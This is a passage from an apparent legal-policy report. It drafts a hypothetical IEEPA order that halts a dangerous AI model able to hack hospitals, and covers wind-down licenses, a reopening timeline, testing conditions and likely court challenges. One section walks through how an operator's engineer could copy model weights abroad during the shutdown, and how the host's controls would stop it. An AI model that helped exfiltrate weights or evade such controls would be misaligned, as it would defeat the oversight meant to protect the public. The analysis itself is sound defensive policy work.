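The licenses should also come out at the same time as the order. OFAC issued a wind-down license for a group of companies on October 19, 2026, the same day it blocked them, according to *October 19, 2026* (2026) on the sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions. In 2019, the Commerce Department restricted exports to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on May 16 but did not license the first exceptions until May 20. A four-day gap like that would disrupt a hospital that lost its software.

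### Why extra time is more dangerous here

A wind-down period mainly protects people who dealt with the target before the government sanctioned it. An American importer may have paid for goods that are still at sea, and a period of 30 days lets the importer collect them. OFAC's *General License No. 36* (2026) gave 30 days to people dealing with Autistici Inventati, an Italian collective that provides email and web hosting. The delay usually does little to weaken the sanctions, because the target gets only one more month of business and can't use the money it earns.

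During a 30-day wind-down period, anyone with an account could still use a dangerous model against a hospital. The operator could also move the weights. If they fill one terabyte, copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, so even a one-hour wind-down leaves time for four complete copies.

OFAC's licenses for blocked ships are a better template for a stop order. One from October 21, 2026 covers winding down, "limited safety and environmental transactions" and unloading cargo, according to its title in Mr. Sanctions' *October 21, 2026* (2026). A blocked tanker still needs a crew, and an oil spill would hurt people who never did business with the tanker's owner. The stop order's licenses should also permit work that prevents harm. A customer who has paid for a year of the designated model will lose money, but that isn't a reason to keep the model running.

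### Three earlier timetables

| Case | What could continue | First deadline | Latest deadline | Renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | New agreements with Americans | July 20, 2024 | July 20, 2024 | None |
| Kaspersky | Updates for existing users, and resale | September 29, 2024 | September 29, 2024 | None |
| Huawei | Support for existing networks and phones | August 19, 2019 | August 13, 2020 | Five |
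| Lukoil | Business with its service stations outside Russia | November 21, 2025 | April 2027 | Four |

Commerce banned software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, under the 2019 communications-technology order after finding that the Russian government could use the software to spy on Americans or sabotage their computers. BIS's *Final Determination* (2024), signed on June 14, gave the company 36 days to stop making new agreements and 107 days to stop updating its software. BIS said the longer period was meant to reduce disruption and let users find alternatives. Safety was another reason, since antivirus software without updates soon stops recognizing new attacks.

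The ban didn't penalize people who kept using the software, and it exempted training, consulting and threat reports that were purely informational. Digital Policy Alert records it as in force on September 29, 2024, the date originally set.

Stopping new sales first made sense in the Kaspersky case because the danger came from the supplier. In the hospital and power-grid example, the danger comes from users, and an attacker who may have opened an account months ago would keep access if the order let existing customers stay. The Commerce Department also did not act urgently against Kaspersky, since the Justice Department had referred the case to it in August 2021, almost three years before the ban.

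People usually cite Huawei's license as a warning about temporary exceptions. The Commerce Department had put the company on an export blacklist, and the license was supposed to last 90 days. In *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross explained that it would let operations "continue for existing Huawei mobile phone users and rural broadband networks". Exporters had to keep certifications showing how they used the license.

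The first renewal extended the Huawei license to November 18, 2019, according to Cooley's *Commerce Department Extends Huawei Reprieve, Adds 46 Affiliates* (2019). Later renewals extended it to February 16, April 1 and May 15, 2020, and BIS's *Temporary General License* (2020) extended it a final time, to August 13. The license was originally issued for 90 days but lasted almost 15 months.

Rural telephone companies were the main reason for the extensions. As many as a quarter of them used Huawei equipment, according to comments summarized in BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), and replacing it took time and money. BIS agreed with the companies that repeated short extensions burdened everyone. In May 2020, Commerce warned that the license might end in August and told companies to prepare individual applications, AJOT reported. It then let the license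 expire but permanently kept the permission for security research and for reporting vulnerabilities.

The Lukoil license is more recent and still in force. When the Treasury sanctioned the Russian oil company in October 2025, OFAC's *General License No. 128* let people buy from, maintain, operate or close its service stations outside Russia until November 21. OFAC later explained that the purpose was to spare retail customers. It has since extended the license repeatedly, which Baker McKenzie calls an "incremental approach". *General License No. 128B* moved the end date to April 29, 2026, and *General License No. 128C* moved it to October 29. A further version, issued on October 15, extends it to April 2027 (Lester and O'Kane 2026, *US extends Lukoil general licenses until April 2027*).

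Kaspersky's deadline probably held because most users could install another antivirus program in an afternoon, while replacing a rural phone network takes much longer. An expiry date in a stop order will be credible only if the people relying on the license have an alternative, so officials should start looking for substitute models for hospitals before the president signs the order.

### Five licenses for the stop order

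These draft licenses are illustrations, like the clauses of the order. The government would issue the licenses free of charge, since a court might treat a fee as a tax that IEEPA doesn't allow.

**These terms apply to all five licenses.** "No license permits anyone to move the weights out of the host's or the government's control, or to reopen the designated model to the public. Anyone who breaks a condition loses the license from that moment. The Secretary may amend or revoke a license by posting the change online."

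**License 1: safe shutdown and evidence.** "For four hours after receiving the order, a host may supply compute to the designated model to stop it without damaging records or other services. The host shall still disconnect users within one hour. [Operator]'s staff in the United States may log in only while a host employee watches and can cut the connection. Nothing may leave the account except records that the host sends to the Secretary. The host shall report every login within 24 hours. The host may store the weights, logs and account records for as long as the order is in effect."

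The license is needed because the compute clause bans supply as soon as the order is signed but gives the host four hours to stop the servers. Without the license, a cautious host might shut them down immediately and lose the records of who was planning an attack.

**License 2: security and incident response.** "The host, and security specialists it has named to the Secretary, may run the designated model on servers with no outside connection to reconstruct an attack or find a weakness that the model could exploit. They may share their findings with the victim and the government. They shall report any suspected theft of the weights within two hours and their other work weekly. This license ends on day 90 unless the Secretary renews it."

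If somebody breaks into a hospital's network on day 5 with attack code the model wrote earlier, investigators may need the model to work out what else the attacker could have done. Commerce's decision to keep the security permission for Huawei suggests a license for such investigations would outlast most of the others.

**License 3: essential users.** "A hospital, utility or emergency service that used the designated model before the order may continue that use through a closed service run by the host. Its software supplier may do the same on its behalf. The host shall confirm the user's identity before connecting it. The closed service may perform only the tasks the user has listed. It may not write or run code, or connect to computers outside the user's own systems. Each user shall register with the Secretary within 72 hours, give a date for switching to another model, and report its progress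 weekly. This license ends on day 30. The Secretary may then extend it for a named user by specific license, for up to 30 days at a time. After day 90, an extension requires a written finding that losing the service would endanger patients or the public."

Drafters could easily forget to name software suppliers in the license, but many hospitals will have no contract with the operator and may not know which model their scheduling program uses. A hospital in Toronto should qualify too. An American host may have trouble confirming the hospital's identity alone, so the license could require the Canadian government to confirm it first.

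**License 4: wages and legal fees.** "If the Secretary blocks the property of [operator] or an affiliate, anyone may pay ordinary wages and benefits to its staff in the United States, and reasonable fees to its lawyers, including from blocked funds. The payer shall report the amounts and recipients every 30 days. Permission to pay wages ends on day 90 unless the Secretary renews it, but permission to pay lawyers lasts as long as the block."

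The order as drafted doesn't forbid paying wages, so this license would matter only if the Secretary used the freeze that the order keeps in reserve. The freeze can cover only foreign persons, so for Operator B the license would apply to the affiliate. The license should still come out at hour 0, because an engineer in Seattle who can read it then has less reason to spend the first evening looking for another job.

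**License 5: testing.** "The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and independent evaluators whom the Secretary names, may run the designated model and repaired versions of it on servers with no outside connection. [Operator] may supply repaired versions and technical help, but may not choose the evaluators or see the tests in advance. Evaluators shall send their results to the Secretary and [operator] within 48 hours of each round of testing, and shall report any new dangerous ability immediately. This license ends on day 90 unless the Secretary renews it."

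The results go to both sides to avoid a problem from the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, which was hard to settle partly because Anthropic said Commerce had given it no details of the danger.

### From hour 0 to day 90

| Time | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | All five licenses take effect, and the host locks the operator's accounts | Same |
| Hour 1 | The host has disconnected every user | Same, except on servers that Operator B has shown serve only Americans |
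| Hour 4 | The public service is off, and the closed service for essential users starts | Same |
| Hour 24 | The host reports, and diplomats ask the affiliate's government about the copy abroad | The host reports, and officials demand a list of every copy from Operator B |
| Day 7 | Testing begins with the host's copy | Testing begins, with help from Operator B's engineers and training records |
| Day 21 | A second round of tests | Earliest reopening to approved security teams |
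| Day 30 | The general permission for essential users ends | Same |
| Day 45 | Earliest reopening to approved security teams | Earliest reopening to identified business customers |
| Day 90 | Earliest reopening to identified business customers; licenses 2 and 5, and wages under license 4, end unless renewed | Earliest full reopening; the same licenses end unless renewed |

The dates after day 7 are based on guesses about how long the checks would take. Operator A's schedule is slower because many of its staff and records are abroad. Operator B might avoid the timetable for its American customers by moving them to separate servers.

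Operator C has no track, because the order prohibits nothing that it does.

If the Secretary does nothing by day 90, the exceptions end and the ban continues. Officials who want to keep an exception must therefore say so and explain why, which might discourage routine renewals like those Huawei received.

### A hospital that cannot switch in time

Suppose a hospital in Ohio schedules surgery with a program that a small software company built on the designated model. The program stops at hour 1 and the closed service starts at hour 4, so staff work from printed lists for about three hours, as they would in any computer failure. On day 10, the software company reports that moving to another model and retesting the program will take four months.

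That puts the switch at about day 130, but the general license ends on day 30. Four months is a plausible estimate. In February 2026, during a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's AI, President Trump told most agencies to stop using it immediately but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out of military platforms, according to PBS. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) describes the period as time to hand the services to another provider. The Pentagon had less reason to rush, because nobody in that dispute thought the model might break into a hospital, but it also has far more engineers than a hospital's software supplier.

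Under license 3, the hospital would need four extensions, two of them after day 90. The Secretary could reasonably grant them. The closed service only handles scheduling for that hospital, so an attacker who stole the hospital's password could use the service only to change when operations take place.

The greater risk is that two thousand such hospitals apply at once. Issuing each one a specific license would recreate the backlog that the general license avoided. The Secretary should be able to see the problem in the weekly reports by about day 14, in time to issue a new general license for users of a particular program. This would in effect renew a temporary license, as Commerce did for Huawei, but for a service that can only schedule surgery.

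The draft does not protect a hospital that uses the model to write code for its own systems or to look for weaknesses in its network, because the closed service bans those tasks. That hospital has to switch to another tool at hour 1 or do without one. The finding that declares the emergency should state openly that some defenders will lose a useful tool.

### A copy made under the shutdown license

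Suppose that at hour 2 one of Operator A's engineers logs in to help with the shutdown and starts a 13-minute transfer to a server in Frankfurt. The transfer is labeled "log archive" but contains the latest version of the weights.

OFAC's standard wording would work badly here because the engineer could argue that keeping a backup abroad is "ordinarily incident" to closing a service, and many companies do keep one. Revoking the license would come too late, and the threat of prison would be less of a deterrent to someone who plans to leave for Frankfurt within days.

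License 1 therefore relies on the host's controls. The host has already blocked transfers out of the account, and its employee watches the session. Only the host may send records out, and only to the government. An engineer who tries to start a transfer gets an error message, and the host reports the attempt. The plan could still fail if the host's employee can't tell a log file from a set of weights, or if an engineer copied the weights before the president signed the order.

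The condition against sending weights abroad also conflicts with the informational-materials exemption, which gives Commerce another reason to send its "is informed" letter at hour 0.

A perfect lock would keep newer versions from leaving and stop the operator from sending the weights to anyone else from that account, but it would not affect the older copy the affiliate already holds.

### Conditions for lifting the order

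The operator can return the model to service in two ways. If retraining removes the model's ability to break into networks, the Secretary can release the new version from the order. If the operator only adds filters that block dangerous requests, the weights are as dangerous as before, so that version needs a license with conditions that last as long as it runs.

Commerce rejected Kaspersky's proposed safeguards for a related reason. The company had pointed to its data-security policies, and BIS answered that its leaders could modify them at will. An operator can switch off a filter even more easily. The conditions should depend on things that outsiders can check:

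**Conditions for reopening.** "The Secretary shall license the public use of the designated model within 14 days of finding that:

1. the version in service did not break into the test networks in at least 300 attempts by evaluators acting under license 5;
2. inspectors have confirmed that every known copy of the original weights, including any held by an affiliate, is in secure storage or destroyed;
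3. [operator] has stopped the model within one hour in an unannounced drill; and
4. [operator] has given the Secretary its records of suspected misuse.

The Secretary shall give written reasons for refusing."

A short test proves very little. If a model fails 30 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). After 300 straight failures, the upper limit is about 1 percent. An attacker with a stolen credit card can make more than 300 attempts, so the evaluators should also use the best prompts and tools they can find, and the operator should keep watching for misuse after the model returns to service.

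The second condition may be the hardest for Operator A to meet, because it requires the affiliate to let inspectors in. It is reasonable to insist on it, because repairing the model in Virginia does not repair the one in a foreign data center.

Under this draft, evaluators test the model and the Secretary makes the decision. The government could instead use a committee, as it does for the export blacklist that includes Huawei. According to BIS, representatives of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company to that list by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. The unanimity rule would let one department keep a popular AI model offline over an unrelated dispute with the operator. A single secretary can act faster but is easier for a president to pressure, so the draft requires written reasons and gives the operator its own copy of the test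 results.

OFAC's ordinary procedure for getting off its blacklist would be a poor substitute. A blocked company can propose remedies such as a reorganization or the resignation of certain managers. OFAC must answer in writing, but it has no deadline and may refuse to meet the company before deciding. Such remedies would also leave the model's hacking ability intact.

The Secretary doesn't have to wait for all four conditions before letting anyone back in. A series of general licenses, each replacing the last, could reopen the model in stages:

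| Stage | Who may use the model | What the operator must show first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluators | Nothing; license 5 covers them from hour 0 |
| 2 | Approved security teams at hospitals, utilities and similar organizations | A passed first round of tests, and a list of every copy of the weights |
| 3 | Business customers whose identity the operator has checked | Two weeks of stage 2 without serious misuse, and a successful shutdown drill |
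| 4 | The public | All four conditions |

Commerce used a similar sequence in June 2026, when it let selected organizations use Mythos 5 before the public got Fable 5 back. Besides being cautious, stage 2 of the stop order lets the security teams use the model to find and repair the weaknesses that made it dangerous, so the hospitals should be safer by the time anyone else has access.

The Secretary should also state what would reverse each stage. If a business customer uses the model to attack a power company during stage 3, the Secretary can revoke the stage 3 license online and return to stage 2 the same day, provided the host has kept the controls it used at hour 0. The license should require the host to keep those controls until stage 4 has lasted 90 days.

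Licensing every use of the model would not end the national emergency, and while the emergency lasts, the Secretary can restore the ban by revoking a license. An operator that has met every condition will therefore want the president to end the emergency promptly. Its customers probably will too, since few companies would build a product on a model that the Secretary could ban again without a new finding.

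## The lawsuits the order would face

An operator that doesn't want to wait 90 days to bring its model back online can ask a court to suspend the stop order the day it takes effect, and the ruling on that request would probably matter more than the final judgment.

### Who could sue, and where

A plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the order caused and that a court could repair. The operator would lose its product, and the cloud host would lose rental income. Customers would lose a tool they have paid for or built a business on, and researchers would lose the chance to study the model.

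Federal law usually lets people sue federal officials in Washington, in the district where the main events happened, or in the plaintiff's home district. Operator A has no American home district, so it would sue in Washington or in the Virginia district where the servers are. Operator B could also sue in its home district. Customers live in many districts, so their lawyers can look for a sympathetic court.

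The host is the least likely to sue, because IEEPA protects it from the operator's claim for breach of contract and large cloud companies sell a lot of services to the government. Customers may well sue before the operator does, as one did in June 2026.

### The Legion LegalTech complaint

On June 23, eleven days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Legion LegalTech sued over the Commerce Department's letter. Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, is American, but some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company asked the federal court in Washington to set the letter aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

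Legion argued that the letter exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Anthropic stayed out of the case and told reporters it was grateful to the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

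Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the dispute had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)), a question no judge answered.

Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man keep suing over the no-fly list after the FBI had removed his name, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back. Commerce had also kept the option of reimposing the controls. But a small company that has its software back has little reason to keep paying lawyers. A stop order that lasted 90 days would give customers much more reason to keep suing.

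### How a judge could suspend the order

A temporary restraining order can come within hours and normally lasts up to 14 days. A preliminary injunction takes longer, because both sides usually file evidence first, but it can last until the case ends. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a plaintiff who wants an injunction must show four things, and judges ask much the same of someone seeking a restraining order:

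- The plaintiff will probably win the case.
- The plaintiff will probably suffer irreparable harm without immediate help.
- That harm outweighs the harm a suspension would do to the government.
- A suspension would serve the public interest.

Lost money usually doesn't count as irreparable harm. Courts in Washington generally require a business to show that the loss threatens its survival, and Legion's lawyers probably had that test in mind when they called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Plaintiffs with a good free-speech claim can show irreparable harm more easily, because the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of that freedom as irreparable.

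The government's best argument at this stage is public safety. *Winter* concerned Navy sonar exercises that might injure whales, and the Court lifted limits on the exercises without deciding whether the Navy had broken environmental law. Proof that a model can hack into hospitals should count for at least as much as the Navy's need to train. But the safety argument won't save the order if the government lacks the legal authority to issue it. In 2021, the Court ended a federal ban on evictions during the pandemic because the health agency that issued it probably lacked the power.

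The order may stay in force even after a plaintiff wins in a lower court. Two lower courts ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs in 2025, but judges paused both rulings. The tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided the case in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The government shouldn't rely on a similar pause, because it can't recall copied weights as it can refund a tariff. If a judge suspended the stop order at noon and an appeals court restored it at three, the operator could have sent the weights abroad more than a dozen times, at 13 minutes a copy. The order should therefore include a fallback (this clause and those below are illustrations): "If a court suspends the ban on running the designated model, the host shall still prevent anyone from copying the weights out of the listed accounts."

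The two sides can also agree to pause some enforcement during the case. In July 2026, the Defense Department agreed not to enforce certain lobbying restrictions against the Chinese company Alibaba while a judge considered its request for an injunction, according to Glicksman (2026), in *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. In a suit over an AI shutdown, the government could make the case less urgent by agreeing to restore unrelated products that were shut down by mistake, though it wouldn't agree to switch a dangerous model back on.

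### The limit on nationwide injunctions

In *Trump v. CASA*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably can't issue injunctions that protect everyone in the country. An injunction may go only as far as needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

That limit helps the government a lot in lawsuits by customers but hardly at all in one by the operator. If a customer such as a law firm wins, the judge can restore that firm's access without restoring anyone else's. If the operator wins, complete relief means letting it run its service, which anyone can then use.

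The government should therefore have a way to serve a single customer who wins in court. It could use the closed service that the draft licenses create for hospitals. Without that option, a judge who wanted to help the law firm might see no choice but to reopen the public service.

Customers have two ways around *CASA*. They can bring a class action, as parents did in the dispute over birthright citizenship, where a New Hampshire judge provisionally certified a nationwide class less than two weeks after the ruling. Or they can ask the court to set aside an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act, though *CASA* did not decide whether courts may set an action aside for everyone or only for those who sued.

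### Evidence the operator cannot see

Section 1702(c) of IEEPA lets the government show classified evidence to the judge without the operator or its lawyers present. This makes it easier to use intelligence about foreign attackers, but it also keeps the operator from pointing out mistakes in the evidence, such as testers giving the model tools that no customer has.

Courts have accepted secret evidence in terrorism cases for more than two decades, but some judges dislike it. When the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's sale or ban in January 2025, it relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had not considered the government's classified filings.

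The tests in the hospital and power-grid example don't need much secrecy. Officials can publish how many simulated networks the model broke into and how often it succeeded, and withhold only the attack methods, which they can show to the judge privately. A case that a judge can explain in a public opinion is also more likely to survive appeal.

### What the tariff ruling decided

President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and then used IEEPA to tax imports from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The six justices in the majority agreed on only part of the reasoning.

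| Reasoning | Justices | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA's list of powers doesn't include taxing | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson | Binding |
| A step this large needs clear authorization from Congress, even in an emergency | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Not binding |
| The ordinary meaning of the text is enough to decide the case | Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Not binding |
| "Regulate" includes tariffs, and the demand for clear authorization doesn't apply to foreign affairs | Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Dissent |

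Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the government couldn't name any law in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. He added that IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made the statute partly unconstitutional. Justice Elena Kagan agreed, noting that IEEPA's nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing combine into 99 possible powers, and that none of the 98 besides the one in dispute raises money.

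Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected in dissent that the majority's reading gives odd results, because a president could block every import from China but couldn't charge a one-dollar tariff.

That oddity favors the stop order because it prohibits rather than taxes. The majority gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example of what IEEPA allows, and to "prohibit" any "use" is one of Kagan's 99 powers. The dissenters read the statute even more broadly. All nine justices could therefore accept that a president may stop a foreign company's model on American servers, but the facts differ so much that nobody can reliably predict the votes.

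Other parts of the opinion could hurt the government's case. The majority described IEEPA's powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". That description covers Operator A and the foreign business of Operator B, but not Operator B's service to a school in Ohio. The Court also called *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the government's main precedent for ordering an operator to shut down, "exceedingly narrow". The order should therefore rely mainly on the ban on running the model, with the shutdown command as a supplement.

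### Why a license should be free

Suppose the Treasury secretary offered Operator A a license to reopen in return for 10 percent of its American revenue. The government could argue that IEEPA expressly mentions licenses. It could also cite *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let President Ford charge license fees on imported oil.

The majority in *Learning Resources* declined to extend *Algonquin*, a case about oil imports, to IEEPA. The law in *Algonquin* mentions duties and lets the president take whatever action he "deems necessary" to adjust imports. IEEPA does neither. It allows the president to issue licenses but doesn't mention charging for them, and a share of revenue looks a lot like a tax.

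A fee would also weaken the government's defense against the other claims. The operator could argue that officials had banned the model in order to sell it back. A judge who believed that would trust the safety finding less.

Payments in kind, such as the compute that Anthropic promised for government testing, raise the same problem less obviously. A stop order could reasonably require enough compute to test the designated model, but requiring free compute for other government projects would amount to charging for the license. The order could settle this with one sentence: "The Secretary shall not charge for a license, or make one depend on a payment, a share of revenue, or services not needed to test the designated model."

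### No authority under IEEPA

The operator would argue that no president has used IEEPA to shut down a popular AI model. Roberts found it telling that no president had used the law for tariffs in its first half century. He also compared the tariffs with earlier cases about student loans ($430 billion), evictions (nearly $50 billion), and pollution rules ("billions of dollars" in costs), and shutting down a leading model could easily cost billions too.

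The government has a better precedent here than it had for tariffs, because Commerce also used IEEPA to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. It can also argue that an order against one named model leaves every competing model on sale.

The operator may also argue that the order doesn't "deal with" the declared threat, as section 1701 of IEEPA requires. The Court of International Trade accepted a version of that argument in May 2025, reasoning that tariffs meant to pressure Canada, Mexico and China didn't deal directly with drug trafficking. The appeals court and the Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds, so courts can follow that reasoning but don't have to.

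A ban on running the designated model deals directly with the danger. Freezing the operator's bank accounts to make it negotiate would look more like the tariffs. The draft order already holds the full freeze in reserve, and this argument is another reason to keep it in reserve.

Operator B still has the best version of the claim, because much of its service has no obvious foreign element. A judge who agreed would probably issue an injunction that let it serve Americans but kept the ban on serving foreign customers.

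### Arbitrary action

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency has to consider the important facts and explain its choice.

Operator A could build a strong case on comparisons like the one Anthropic made between Fable 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. If officials stopped one model and ignored five others with the same ability, they would have to explain why. They would also need to show that they had considered a smaller step, such as a filter, and the effect on the hospitals that relied on the model.

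The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover the president's own decisions, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president isn't an agency. A plaintiff can still argue that the president had no authority or violated the Constitution, but not just that the decision was badly reasoned.

Having the president, rather than a secretary, make the main finding also makes it harder to use the act to get around *CASA*. Challengers could still contest the secretary's later licensing decisions, so the draft requires written reasons for refusing to reopen the model.

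The drafters should compile a thorough record. Whatever the formal claim, a judge weighing the public interest will want to know what other models can do, so the testers should run the same tests on several competing models before the president signs the order.

### Free speech

Operators, customers and researchers could all argue in court that the order silences them. People use AI models to write novels, court filings and political speeches, and the order would take one of these models away from millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

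In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use it to create, but not its weights. Their main authority is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic's encryption program. The judges treated the program's source code as expression because people could read it, but an appeals court did not extend that reasoning to code meant only for machines. Weights look more like the second kind. Mark and Scher stress that *Bernstein* isn't binding, so their view is a prediction about what courts will do.

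Courts have only begun to consider whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. In May 2025, a Florida judge hearing a case against Character.AI wasn't prepared to call its chatbot's output speech at that early stage, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. Customers could use the same right to challenge a stop order. This matters most for Operator A, because foreign organizations have no First Amendment rights for what they do abroad, but its American customers do have First Amendment rights.

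The government would rely on *TikTok v. Garland*, the January 2025 decision upholding the law that required TikTok's sale or ban. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, which required the law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It accepted protecting the data of 170 million American users as such an interest. Preventing break-ins at hospitals is at least as important and just as unrelated to suppressing speech.

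But Congress passed the TikTok law after years of debate and gave the company 270 days to find a buyer. The president alone would issue the stop order, and it would take effect at once. The Supreme Court also stressed that its ruling on the TikTok law was narrow.

The sanctions on the International Criminal Court show how an IEEPA order can fail this test. President Trump's February 2025 order barred Americans from providing services to the court's prosecutor once the government had sanctioned him. In July 2025, a federal judge in Maine blocked penalties against two American human-rights advocates. She found that the order restricted much more speech than its purpose required, because it covered help to the prosecutor even on cases unrelated to the United States or its allies.

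The stop order should therefore ban running the designated model without restricting related speech. The draft already lets people publish research about the model and keep its earlier answers. Licensing also needs care, because a rule that makes people ask permission before speaking is a "prior restraint". Mark and Scher think courts would accept an approval system for AI models if it had enough procedural safeguards. OFAC's open-ended licensing is a poor fit, so the order should add a deadline: "The Secretary shall decide a researcher's application to study the designated model within seven days, and shall give written reasons for a refusal."

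The company could also challenge the order as retaliation, because the First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for criticizing them. Anthropic is already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. A California judge appeared unconvinced that the label reflected a real security threat rather than retaliation, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*.

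The government has done better in Washington, where a divided appeals court let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The best protection against a retaliation claim is a standard that officials set before they know which company will fail it. Testing competing models would also help, especially if the government acts against every model that gets the same result.

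### Notice and a hearing

The Constitution normally requires the government to give notice and a hearing before it takes someone's property. Operator B would say that it lost its main product without either.

In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an American company with Chinese owners challenged President Obama's order to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The appeals court in Washington held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Operator A could probably make a similar claim, because the same court has held that foreign organizations with property or a presence in the United States are entitled to due process. Customers have a weaker claim. In 1980, the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing before the government cut off the home's funding, because the harm to them was indirect.

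The government can act first and hold the hearing later when delay would defeat its purpose. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning, partly because the owner could have sailed it away. Weights are much easier to move than a yacht. But a later hearing still has to happen, and two cases about charities show where the Treasury went wrong:

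- **Al Haramain.** In 2012, a federal appeals court found that OFAC had given an Oregon charity only one of its three reasons for freezing its assets. OFAC had also made no effort to soften its use of secret evidence, for instance with an unclassified summary. The charity stayed on the blacklist because the court thought a fair process would have produced the same result.
- **KindHearts.** OFAC froze an Ohio charity's assets in 2006 during an investigation. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that the charity had received neither adequate notice nor a meaningful chance to respond.

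Both courts also held that freezing an American organization's property is a seizure that normally requires a warrant. *Al Haramain* binds federal courts in California and Washington State, where many AI and cloud companies are based. So if OFAC wants to freeze a small American company's encrypted file while it investigates, it should ask a judge for a warrant the same day.

A hearing clause would remove much of the remaining risk: "Within 48 hours of signing, the Secretary shall give [operator] the reasons for this order and an unclassified summary of the evidence. The Secretary shall let any lawyer for [operator] who holds a security clearance see the classified evidence where it is safe to do so. Within seven days, [operator] may answer the evidence before an official who took no part in the testing. Within three days of the hearing, that official shall recommend in writing whether to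 keep, narrow or lift the order."

A hearing in the first week would probably help the government in court even if the official recommended keeping every part of the order. When judges find a procedural fault, they usually order a better procedure, so a plaintiff who has already had a hearing has less to ask for. The hearing might also show that the testers were wrong, and it's better to learn that early.

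### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. An operator could claim billions of dollars in compensation by arguing that a model it can't run is worth nothing.

Courts have usually rejected claims for compensation over sanctions. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), Americans who had lost jobs in Libya because of an IEEPA order received nothing. The cloud host would have trouble too, because the government doesn't normally owe compensation when a lawful order makes somebody else's contract impossible to perform. The basic claim is weak for both operators because the ban is temporary and leaves ownership with them.

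The testing license creates a better takings claim, because it lets evaluators run the operator's model without the operator's consent. The government would then be using the property, not just stopping the owner from using it. Evaluators might also reveal trade secrets, which the Supreme Court treated as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

The order can limit this risk by restricting what evaluators do with the weights: "Evaluators shall use the weights only to test the designated model, shall keep [operator]'s trade secrets confidential, and shall delete their copies when testing ends." The government could also offer a reasonable fee for the testing, which would be small compared with the cost of a trial.

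A takings claim can win compensation but can't get the model switched back on. The Court of Federal Claims hears large takings claims and can award money years later. Because that remedy exists, judges generally won't block the order itself on takings grounds. Operator A can sue in that court only if its home country lets Americans bring similar claims against its government.

### Which claims could stop the order quickly

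The ratings below are estimates that assume the president makes the main finding and the order includes the clauses above. The exemption for information, which judges relied on to protect TikTok in 2020, is included because a challenge based on it could succeed as quickly as any claim discussed here.

| Claim | Order against Operator A | Order against Operator B | When it could halt the order |
|---|---|---|---|
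| No authority under IEEPA | Weak | Strong for service to Americans | Within days |
| Exemption for information | Moderate, mainly for users abroad | Strong for foreign customers | Within days |
| Free speech | Moderate, mainly through American customers | Moderate to strong | Within days |
| Retaliation for criticism | Depends on the evidence of motive | Depends on the evidence of motive | Within days, if the evidence is clear |
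| Arbitrary agency action | Weak, except against license decisions | Weak, except against license decisions | Only later |
| No notice or hearing | Weak if a prompt hearing follows | Moderate if a prompt hearing follows | Only later, and probably only in part |
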